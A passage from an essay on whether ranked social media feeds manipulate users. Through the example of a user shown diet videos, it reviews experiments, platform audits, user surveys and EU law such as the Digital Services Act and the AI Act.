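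Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Affective polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so the result may be partly due to chance, although it is similar to Piccardi's. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. They could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might have a larger effect.

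The alternative rankings cut time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but raised it on X by 0.32. A company that defends a harmful ranking by saying any other would ruin its business should therefore have to produce evidence. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences, particularly when the researchers added news or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes.

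Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical questions. Their participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which a loyal party member might not welcome. If Facebook secretly did this to everyone, it would change people's political feelings without their consent, though for a better reason than advertising revenue. It could avoid most of the problem by offering the new ranking as an option and explaining its purpose.

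### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Turning off a ranked feed may not undo the effects of turning it on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the feed on and off by randomly assigning 4,965 active American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023. About three-quarters of them had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

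Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and affective polarization didn't detectably change. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

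The ranked feed was about 20% more likely than the chronological feed to show a conservative post and 3% more likely to show a liberal one. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds.

Suppose Mara follows a dozen diet presenters whom the ranking recommended, then switches to a chronological feed. She will still see their videos, newest first. This helps explain why switching Facebook's algorithm off in 2020 seemed to change so little. It also weakens the argument that anyone who dislikes a ranked feed can simply leave it.

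The difference between the two directions may have other causes. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more often. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for others, such as how much someone likes to be in control. They also had to trust most participants to keep to the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had done so at least most of the time. The results come from one platform in one summer, and the researchers warn that they may not apply to others.

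An experiment that finds no effect on individuals can miss effects on public debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate that a chronological feed would make public debate on X less segregated, although Gauthier's experiment found no significant effect on individuals' polarization. This estimate matters more for arguments about harm to the public than for Mara's complaint, which is about what the company did to her.

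### Time people would rather not have spent

The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied how much people use their phones. Their experiment, cited earlier as evidence that people will set limits on their own phone use, also tested whether using these apps makes people want to use them more.

For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, so using them more probably makes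 it easier to keep using them more.

The mathematical models rest on a guess about whether seeing more of something increases a person's appetite for it. This result is some evidence that it does, at least for apps as a whole, but it doesn't show that watching diet videos makes anyone more interested in dieting.

The economists define a self-control problem as using something more than one would have chosen in advance. The 22 minutes a day that participants saved by setting limits probably understates the long-run effect of poor self-control, because each extra session also encourages later ones. The economists used a model that accounts for this to estimate the long-run effect at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that the limits remove self-control problems entirely. If they remove only some of them, the true figure is higher.

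In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that, according to the model, self-control problems account for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. They also note that the study took place during the pandemic, before short videos became so common, and that the participants weren't representative of American adults.

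This fits the idea of weakness of will in Noggle's Mistake Account and suggests that Mara's midnight viewing isn't unusual. But the experiment didn't change how any app ranks its content, and it can't show that a company exploited anyone's weakness. Many people eat more cake than they planned to, and we don't usually say that the baker manipulated them. We would think worse of a baker who recorded when each customer's willpower ran out and sent them cake at that time.

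Overuse doesn't necessarily mean harm overall because, as Allcott and colleagues point out, people can use something more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. The payments improved people's reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better, while the limits had no significant effect on it.

### Beliefs, feelings, conduct and time

These experiments measured different things, so a null result in one doesn't contradict an effect in another. A dash in the table means the outcome isn't among an experiment's main results.

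| Experiment | Beliefs and opinions | Feelings | Conduct | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | – | Only indirectly, through words | About one emotional word in a thousand | – |
| Guess and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change | Less activity | Large fall |
| Piccardi and colleagues | – | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | No significant change | No significant change |
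| Stray and colleagues | No change in news knowledge | 0.027 standard deviations less polarized | – | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change in polarization | Followed more conservative accounts | Less likely to cut back |
| Allcott and colleagues, limits | – | No significant change in well-being | 78% set and kept binding limits | 22 minutes a day less |

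Most of these experiments are about politics. None tested whether a ranked feed gives people new tastes or changes how they see their bodies, which is what Mara complains about.

An average near zero may also hide large effects on a few people. If a new ranking made 20 people in every 1,000 feel 50 degrees colder towards the other party and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only one degree. The margin of error in Piccardi's experiment was about two degrees either way, so a study of that size probably wouldn't detect that change. If the ranking also made another 20 people feel 50 degrees warmer, the average wouldn't change at all.

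Researchers can't solve this by looking at one person, because nobody can see how Mara would have felt with a different feed. They can check whether people with the new feed ended up differing more from one another than people in the control group did, which may be a sign that a few of them changed a lot. They can also study people they have reason to think are vulnerable, such as those recovering from an eating disorder, though it would be hard to justify showing them more diet videos. Either approach usually needs a large sample. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between groups, although the results suggest the algorithm mainly affected Republicans and independents.

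A large average effect can mislead too, because Mara can't tell from it whether the feed changed her or only other people.

Even a large effect wouldn't show whether the feed persuaded people or manipulated them. Two people might switch to X's ranked feed and come to oppose aid to Ukraine. One might read an activist's argument about the cost, check the figures and change his mind. The other might see so many jokes about Zelensky that she starts to dislike him. Both would count equally towards the average effect, but only the first would clearly be responding to reasons.

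To try to separate the two, researchers could show one group strong arguments for a view and another group weak ones, keeping the number of posts and their tone the same. If both groups changed their minds equally, the quality of the reasons evidently made little difference, and Douglas's right against mental interference might apply. Researchers could also apply Nozick's test to opinions by telling people afterwards how the feed had chosen their posts and checking whether they still held their new views.

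## Audits and surveys of working feeds

Platforms rarely let outsiders change their rankings, so most researchers have to study feeds without altering them. Some write software that poses as a user. Others ask real users to donate their data, search years of records, or send out questionnaires. Studies that examine what a feed shows are usually called audits.

### Scripted accounts

A scripted account follows fixed rules, such as watching every cooking video to the end and skipping everything else. Researchers know exactly what the account did, so they can see how the feed responds.

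*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used such accounts to test whether TikTok users can get rid of a subject after showing an interest in it. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 recommended videos and watched only those on its subject. The cooking and betting accounts each got 89 videos on their subject, and the fitness account got 76. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 videos about cooking, three about fitness and three about betting.

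The researchers then copied an account's viewing history to several new accounts by sending TikTok the same data that the original account's app had sent. The copies started with near-identical levels of personalisation, so any later difference probably came from how each copy was used afterwards. In the first test, the researchers used copies of a cooking account to respond to cooking videos in three different ways.

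| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The "Not Interested" button brought the feed close to that of an account with no history. It worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 later runs across the three subjects and about equally well in the other five. But users can reach the button only through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger down on the video, and many may never find it.

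Finally, some accounts that had been rejecting a subject began watching it again. In all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five betting runs, accounts that had only skipped the videos and then went back to watching got significantly more of them than accounts that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse". Relapses were less common among accounts that had used "Not Interested".

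These accounts had started watching every video on the subject again, so the feed was not necessarily at fault, although the word suggests it was. Someone who had lost interest in cooking and then returned to it would want to see more cooking videos, but a gambler who had asked for no more betting videos and then watched one in a weak moment would not want more of them. The accounts behave identically in both cases, so we can't determine from the audit which response is right. A company that cared about the difference could give more weight to the button than to later viewing.

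In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested whether TikTok distinguishes people looking for help from people expressing distress. In January 2026 they ran 30 new accounts for a week. On the first day, half searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". After that, some accounts lingered on mental-health videos, some skipped them, and some watched every video for the same few seconds.

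What the accounts watched affected their feeds far more than what they had searched for. Mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for those that skipped them, and 16–20% for those that treated every video alike. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more harmful videos than supportive ones. Every group got some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

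Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on a feed. Their design doesn't quite show this because every account made a search, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 11–20% a new user would have seen without one. The accounts that "avoided" mental-health videos also watched each one for about seven seconds first, which TikTok may have treated as mild interest. Kaplan's accounts, by comparison, skipped within two seconds. The harm labels, which came from a language model, are another weakness. When a person checked 100 of them, they scored only 65% on a measure where 100% is perfect agreement.

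Scripted accounts also tend to behave unlike typical users. Those in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) watched about 500 videos a day, whereas the median user watches about 90, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). Platforms also keep changing, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which repeated earlier audits, found that many of their results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date.

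An audit comparing TikTok, YouTube and Instagram found that accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful videos sooner and more often than adults' accounts did. Another audit, which Jamie and colleagues cite, found almost no difference between children's and adults' accounts on TikTok. Either result would count against a company's claim to protect children, but neither reliably predicts what a child will see next year.

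Even a perfect audit of this kind would measure only exposure. Kaplan's fitness accounts received dozens of exercise videos, but they were run by software, so the videos could not make them want a different body. We can still use these audits to learn how much control users have over what they see. If Mara tried to get rid of the diet videos by scrolling past them, she would probably still see a fair number, and the company could hardly treat her continued exposure as evidence that she had agreed to them.

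### Separating the feed from the user

Suppose an audit of Mara's own account found that half her feed was about dieting. The company could reply that she chose those videos and the ranking was only based on her choices. To test that claim, we need to know what she would have watched if she had left every choice to the recommender.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared the political videos people chose to watch with those YouTube's recommendations would have led them to. They picked 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Most of the 125 came from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four scripted accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.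 The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one taking the top recommendation beside the video, one a random recommendation from the same list, and one a random recommendation from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations played less partisan videos than the real users had watched. The gap was small for people with moderate tastes and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Even after a burst of far-right videos, YouTube recommended less partisan videos than the users chose themselves.

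In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right recommendations beside the video nearly disappeared after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that popular stories overstate the manipulative power of algorithms. Their findings are good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes people towards extremes whatever they choose to watch. But the results apply only to desktop viewing since 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content, and the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

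A more serious limit for our purposes is that the method treats whatever the real person watched, beyond what the recommender would have picked, as that person's own preference. But these people were already using YouTube before the records began, and its recommendations may have helped form their tastes. If we ran the experiment on Mara after her month of diet videos, the accounts that simply follow the recommendations might well watch fewer diet videos than she does. The company would say this proves the interest is hers, though she could answer that the feed gave it to her in the first three weeks.

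The scripted accounts also picked the top item or a random one, and people don't choose like that. A recommender that offers one alarming video among 29 dull ones looks mild on average, but an anxious viewer may pick the alarming one every time.

### Feeds that real users donated

Some researchers avoid these problems by asking people to donate records of what they were shown. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) collected timelines through a browser extension and found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic posts over other posts from the accounts people followed.

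*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024), the study of donated data closest to Mara's case, examined 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained 335% more dieting videos, 146% more videos about appearance and 142% more about exercise.

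These differences are large, but they don't show whether the illness or the diet videos came first. People with anorexia may linger on diet videos because they are ill, and a feed that ranks by viewing time will show them more of them. That would not clear the company, but the complaint would be that it exploited a weakness rather than created a desire.

A later paper, *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), looked at videos meant to help people recover from eating disorders. Of 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags, half contained elements that could encourage an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons. The researchers also analysed a month of donated data from 42 patients. Those who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Some of this reflects how much each person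 used TikTok, but the correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for usage.

A patient who uses TikTok to get better may find it hard to get the helpful videos without the harmful ones. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, young people with eating disorders told interviewers that after watching a single video, they couldn't escape others like it, a pattern the researchers call "View One, See More".

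The 2026 paper found no evidence that patients who saw more recovery videos had milder or more severe symptoms. With only 42 participants, it could easily have missed a small or moderate effect. The researchers also identified videos by their hashtags, so they would have missed a harmful video with harmless hashtags.

### How hard it is to leave a category

If a feed traps people in a subject, leaving that subject should take more effort than it otherwise would. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) proposed a measure of this effort, called Barrier-to-Exit, and illustrated it with ratings from a university-run film website. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied the measure to a commercial recommender, using 20 years of book ratings on Amazon.

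The measure first gives each person a score for each category in each period, by multiplying their rating of every book by how well the book fits the category and adding up the results. It then works out the person's usual range of scores. Someone counts as leaving a category when their score goes from above this range to below it. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between:

barrier to exit = sum of category scores between the high point and the low point

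Suppose Mara usually rates diet books between 2 and 6. If her ratings go 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, her barrier is 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. If they go 7, 4, 1, it is 4. In the first case, she had to rate more diet books before her ratings showed that she had lost interest.

Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year between 1998 and 2018, or roughly 43% in total, after adjusting for how many books people rated. This is what we would expect if Amazon's recommendations had become harder to escape, but Rystrøm admits that it is no "smoking gun". Amazon's recommender relies heavily on what people browse and buy, which the ratings only partly reflect. The ratings also don't show which books Amazon had recommended, so a reader who slowly tires of thrillers gets the same score as one who keeps being tempted back.

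The measure also covers only about 50,000 of the roughly 15 million people in the data, because the rest had not rated enough books or had not changed their ratings enough to have a score. It assigns no barrier to anyone who never left a category, so it can't detect the people a recommender has trapped most completely.

### What people see and what they say they want

Brown's argument that feeds make people act against their own wishes needs evidence that attention-grabbing posts are disproportionately ones people would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide some in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets each would have seen in the ranked feed, along with the ten latest from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the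 tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Readers still slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06. They clearly preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18.

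This supports Brown's claim about politics but not about feeds in general. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spend more time with the ranked feed, and for most subjects the feed doesn't seem to gain that extra time by showing them what they don't want. We can't tell from this whether diet videos are more like political tweets or tweets on other subjects.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets people said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People understandably wanted less hostility towards their own side, but giving them that may not improve their politics. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might do better.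 Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study captured each feed at only one moment.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, rather than about individual posts. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in the users' feeds. The values in posts from accounts people followed tended to match their own (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted tended slightly the other way (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

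Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue, and X gives predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes. If so, the ranking shows people more of what they object to. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested this explanation, and few of their participants liked, reposted or replied to anything during the day they were observed. A mismatch in values also isn't always unwelcome, since someone who cares about kindness may want to read about cruelty to oppose it.

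What people say they want from a feed depends on how researchers ask. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among the posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The limited coins made them prioritize, which a yes-or-no question doesn't. But people may give more coins to serious news in front of a researcher, and that wouldn't prove that they had read a celebrity story against their will.

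### Who knows that a feed is ranked

Users can't consent to a ranking they don't know about. In a 2015 study, more than half of 40 Facebook users didn't know that software was choosing their posts. People still cite this result, but the sample was small and ranked feeds are now far more familiar.

Users can know that a feed is ranked without knowing how to change it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to affect their recommendations. This is worrying because Kaplan found that a similar button is the best tool TikTok users have.

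A 2025 survey by the consumer organisation Euroconsumers covered 12- to 17-year-olds in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. According to the Lisbon Council's summary, 42% said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds. Half appreciated that algorithms saved them time, but 68% wanted more control, and 57% said algorithms kept them online for longer than they intended.

The last figure is good evidence of regret but weaker evidence about its cause. A teenager who meant to stop at ten and stopped at midnight doesn't know whether she would have stopped sooner with a chronological feed. The 42% is also ambiguous, because someone can know that software ranks her feed and still not notice it while she is scrolling.

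People may normally be unaware of how a feed influences them. *The Ranking Effect* found that people favoured posts that appeared higher up without recognising that position had influenced them. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that feeds manipulate people by bypassing their reasoning, but it isn't conclusive, since people who read from the top down will pay more attention to the first item in any list, including a shopping list.

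Awareness of algorithmic influence may not help users much. In *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, Zhu and Wang (2026) gave Chinese undergraduates choices in which some options were labelled as recommended by an algorithm. The labels swayed students more when they were choosing products quickly than when they were forming opinions at leisure. Students who were more aware of algorithmic influence were not significantly better at resisting it. This is evidence against the idea that a company could solve the problem of manipulation by telling people about it, though a label in an experiment is much simpler than a feed.

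### What ordinary people call manipulation

Surveys can also check whether other people share philosophers' intuitions about manipulation. For *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, researchers asked 961 people in 27 countries to describe a time they suspected that someone had manipulated them unconsciously. Marketing accounted for 45% of the examples. Media, including social media, accounted for 11%, the same share as psychological research. Answers to follow-up questions didn't reliably differ by country, age, education or politics, which is some evidence that the concept isn't only Western.

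Participants also thought they had kept some free choice even while someone was manipulating them. This fits Buss's and Renzo's view that manipulators rely on their victims to choose, and fits less well with the claim that a manipulator takes over a person's decisions.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, people who thought about manipulation in general named research and therapy as the most likely places for it, perhaps partly because of films about hypnotists. Those who thought about their own lives named media and marketing.

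*Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* tested which features of an influence people care about. It used invented stories in which another person affects someone's vote or a phone app affects what someone eats. The stories varied in whether the influence worked through reasons and whether the person influenced had authorised it beforehand. Respondents readily recognised both differences, which suggests that people who aren't philosophers also recognise the distinctions about reasons and consent that we have been applying to Mara's feed.

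When a company says its users accept a practice, a survey can test that factual claim. A survey can't decide whether the practice is manipulative, because most people might be wrong about that, as they have been about other moral matters.

### Measuring autonomy

In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (2020), the engineer Lav Varshney suggested that researchers could measure recommenders' effect on autonomy directly, using questionnaires psychologists already had. One of these, the Index of Autonomous Functioning, covers how far people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experiences, and how easily others control them. The index measures a trait of individuals, but Varshney proposed averaging many users' scores to rate a recommender, and eventually designing recommenders to score well.

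Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, adapted five statements from an existing measure of autonomy, such as "The system let the user be in control of what they did", and asked 328 people to apply them to eight kinds of app. In the ratings, social media stood out as a particular threat to autonomy. Explaining why the app had made a recommendation didn't significantly improve ratings overall, though it helped with a navigation app. However, participants only watched videos of someone else using made-up apps, so the scores reflect people's opinions of social media more than its effects on them.

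In one part of Zhu and Wang's research, students gave up personalised feeds for 14 days but kept using the same platforms. The students reported seeing a wider range of content. Their sense of making their own decisions fell at first and then recovered. When they went back to personalised feeds, the range of content soon narrowed again.

The initial fall makes it harder to use such scores to rate feeds. After a few days, the change would have seemed to make people less autonomous, when they may only have been getting used to choosing more for themselves. Chronological feeds also show people more of their friends' posts, which could affect how independent they feel.

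A larger difficulty is that people can feel autonomous when they aren't. Iago succeeds because Othello believes he has reached his own conclusions, and Othello might have rated himself highly for acting on his values. A feed that changed what a user valued could raise her score, because her actions would then fit her new values better. Low scores are a little more informative, since people who feel controlled at least have a reason to investigate, but these people may blame the algorithm for a habit they would have had anyway.

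Researchers could learn more by combining these methods. They could ask new users what they want from a feed and how they would like their tastes to change, record everything the feed shows them for several months, and then ask again. If Mara had said at the start that she wanted recipes and no diet advice, and researchers could see from the records that the feed showed her diet videos before she had watched any, the company would struggle to claim that it had only followed her interests. To show that the videos had changed her mind, researchers would still need a comparable group of people with a different feed.

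## Legal protections for the mind and for choice

A court won't enforce Mara's moral right, if she has one, unless some law recognises it. Suppose she lives in Lisbon and asks a lawyer about her month of diet videos. Human rights treaties protect her thoughts in very strong terms, but they mainly bind governments. EU regulations bind the company directly, though regulators do most of the enforcement.

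### Freedom of thought and of opinion

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, gives everyone a right to "freedom of thought, conscience and religion" and a right to "hold opinions without interference". Governments may restrict what people say, for example to protect someone's reputation, but the UN committee that interprets the treaty allows no restrictions on what people think.

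Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, devoted a 2021 report to freedom of thought. He interpreted it to mean that nobody may force us to reveal our thoughts, punish us for them or impermissibly alter them, and that governments should create conditions in which people can think freely. He suggested looking at consent, concealment, imbalances of power and harm to decide whether an alteration is impermissible.

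Mara has a fair case on most of these factors. Her consent was weak, the company keeps its weights secret, and it knows far more about her than she knows about it. It is unclear whether the videos harmed her. But Shaheed didn't say how much each factor should count, and his report doesn't bind any court.

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, came closer to describing feeds in a 2019 declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms. Its Committee of Ministers warned about "fine grained, sub-conscious and personalised levels of algorithmic persuasion". It suggested that unacceptable manipulation might be "influence that is subliminal, exploits existing vulnerabilities or cognitive biases", or might encroach on the independence and authenticity of people's decisions. The committee encouraged governments to hold public debates about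 where to set the limit but did not set one itself, and the declaration isn't binding either.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a thought. The UN committee describes the right as covering "freedom of thought on all matters", which presumably includes everyday opinions about food. The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about convictions, which the Convention protects only if they reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". If judges applied that test to thoughts, a settled belief that thin people are more disciplined might qualify, but an urge to watch one more video would not. In *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones argues for a much wider right that would cover outward acts that are part of thinking, such as writing a diary or searching the internet, and would protect people's control over their own attention.

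The dispute matters because the right is absolute. If Mara's midnight urge is a thought and the ranking interferes with it, no justification would make the interference lawful. The same would apply to a bakery that lets the smell of bread drift into the street. Judges could avoid this result by excluding urges from the right, or by holding that only serious influences interfere with a thought. Keese and Leiser's test takes the second approach, and its criteria include how long an influence lasts and whether it is concealed.

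Even if Mara won that argument, she couldn't take the company to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints only against states. She would have to argue that Portugal had failed to protect her. The court has held that governments must sometimes protect people from one another, such as by acting against a violent husband. But Portugal could point to the EU rules that already regulate feeds, and she would have to show that these fell well short of the protection it owed her.

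### Mental integrity

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". This right may fit Mara's case better, because a change in what she wants could affect her mental integrity whether or not it counts as a thought. The Charter also allows proportionate limits on most rights, so a court could weigh the company's reasons, much as philosophers do when they ask whether an infringement is a violation.

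The second half of Article 3 is about medicine and biology. It requires consent to treatment and forbids selling parts of the human body, which suggests that the drafters were thinking more of patients than of phone users. But the first half is not limited to those fields, and Douglas and Forsberg's broad understanding of mental integrity would fit its wording.

The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has let workers rely on a few Charter rights directly against private employers, including the right to paid holiday. Letting Mara rely on the right to mental integrity in the same way would be a much bigger step, because that right is less clearly defined. For now, Article 3 is more likely to help her by influencing how judges interpret the EU's other rules.

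### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to run their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise distorts their ability to make "free and informed decisions". According to the notes at the start of the act, which help judges interpret it, a practice can distort decisions "either on purpose or in effect", so the company couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody meant to influence Mara in this way. She also wouldn't have to show that she was harmed.

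Article 25 is close to a legal right not to be manipulated, but it has a large exception for practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. Consumer law covers most of what businesses do to sell things to people, and the ranking depends on Mara's personal data, so the company has a good argument that Article 25 doesn't apply to her feed.

It is also unclear whether the order of a feed is part of an interface. The act defines an interface as any software, including apps, which is broad enough to cover a feed's order. But its examples of manipulation are about other things, such as repeatedly asking the same question or making a service harder to leave than to join.

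Other articles deal with ranking directly. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions the main parameters of its recommender system and why some matter more than others. Mara could learn from this that viewing time counts for a lot. She still wouldn't learn exactly how much each parameter counts, or that the system had detected her worry about her weight.

Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option that isn't based on profiling. A chronological feed would qualify, but so would a list of the most popular videos in Portugal, which might still include many diet videos in January. The effects of a ranked feed may also continue after people switch it off, because they have followed accounts it recommended, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

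Articles 34 and 35 require the same large platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems, and the risks include serious harm to people's "physical and mental well-being". This duty suits the available evidence better than a duty to Mara would, because experiments and audits can show that a feed endangers some of its users without showing which ones. A regulator who wants the company to change its weights doesn't need to identify those users. A company could use a method like Carroll and colleagues' to estimate how much a new ranking would shift people's preferences.

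Companies must also assess risks to fundamental rights. The act names several, including dignity, privacy and consumer protection, but not freedom of thought or mental integrity. The list isn't exhaustive, so a regulator could still ask about those two.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems altogether. Many recommender systems would count as AI under the act, but the ban applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

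1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Mara would struggle with each of these. The videos aren't subliminal, since she can see them. "Purposefully" suggests that someone must have chosen the technique because it manipulates people, although according to the notes to the act, nobody needs to have intended the harm. She would also have to show what she would have decided with a different feed, and she can't show that from her viewing history. A few skipped lunches are probably not significant harm, though an eating disorder would be.

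The notes recognise that harm can build up over time, which is how a feed would usually cause it, and say that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The Chartered Governance Institute thinks the ban could cover certain addictive features. The ban would apply most clearly to a company that identified people with eating disorders and deliberately showed them videos praising starvation.

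Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. Some eating disorders might count as disabilities, but the article doesn't list loneliness.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would replace the EU's main directive on unfair business practices, which dates from 2005. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive predates the "data and attention economy". Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after it entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

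Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, its wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the new ban would cover every business with an online interface and close the gap left by the older act's exception. Because the interface need only be "likely" to manipulate consumers, Mara wouldn't have to prove that it had manipulated her in particular.

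The proposal still faces the vagueness that made Sunstein cautious about a legal right. It defines dark patterns as interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate consumers (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*), which leaves judges to decide what counts as manipulation. A blacklist gives clearer guidance by banning ten practices outright. They include false claims that stock is running low, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). None of these examples concerns the order of videos in a feed. The Commission could add to the list later without a new law.

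A change to the definition of "transactional decision" may matter more for feeds. Consumer law protects these decisions, and the term sounds like it means purchases. Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service also counts, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They regard this as a clarification of how lawyers already interpret the old directive. Mara pays nothing for her feed, but if an unfair practice keeps her watching at midnight when she would otherwise have gone to bed, it has distorted a decision that the law protects.

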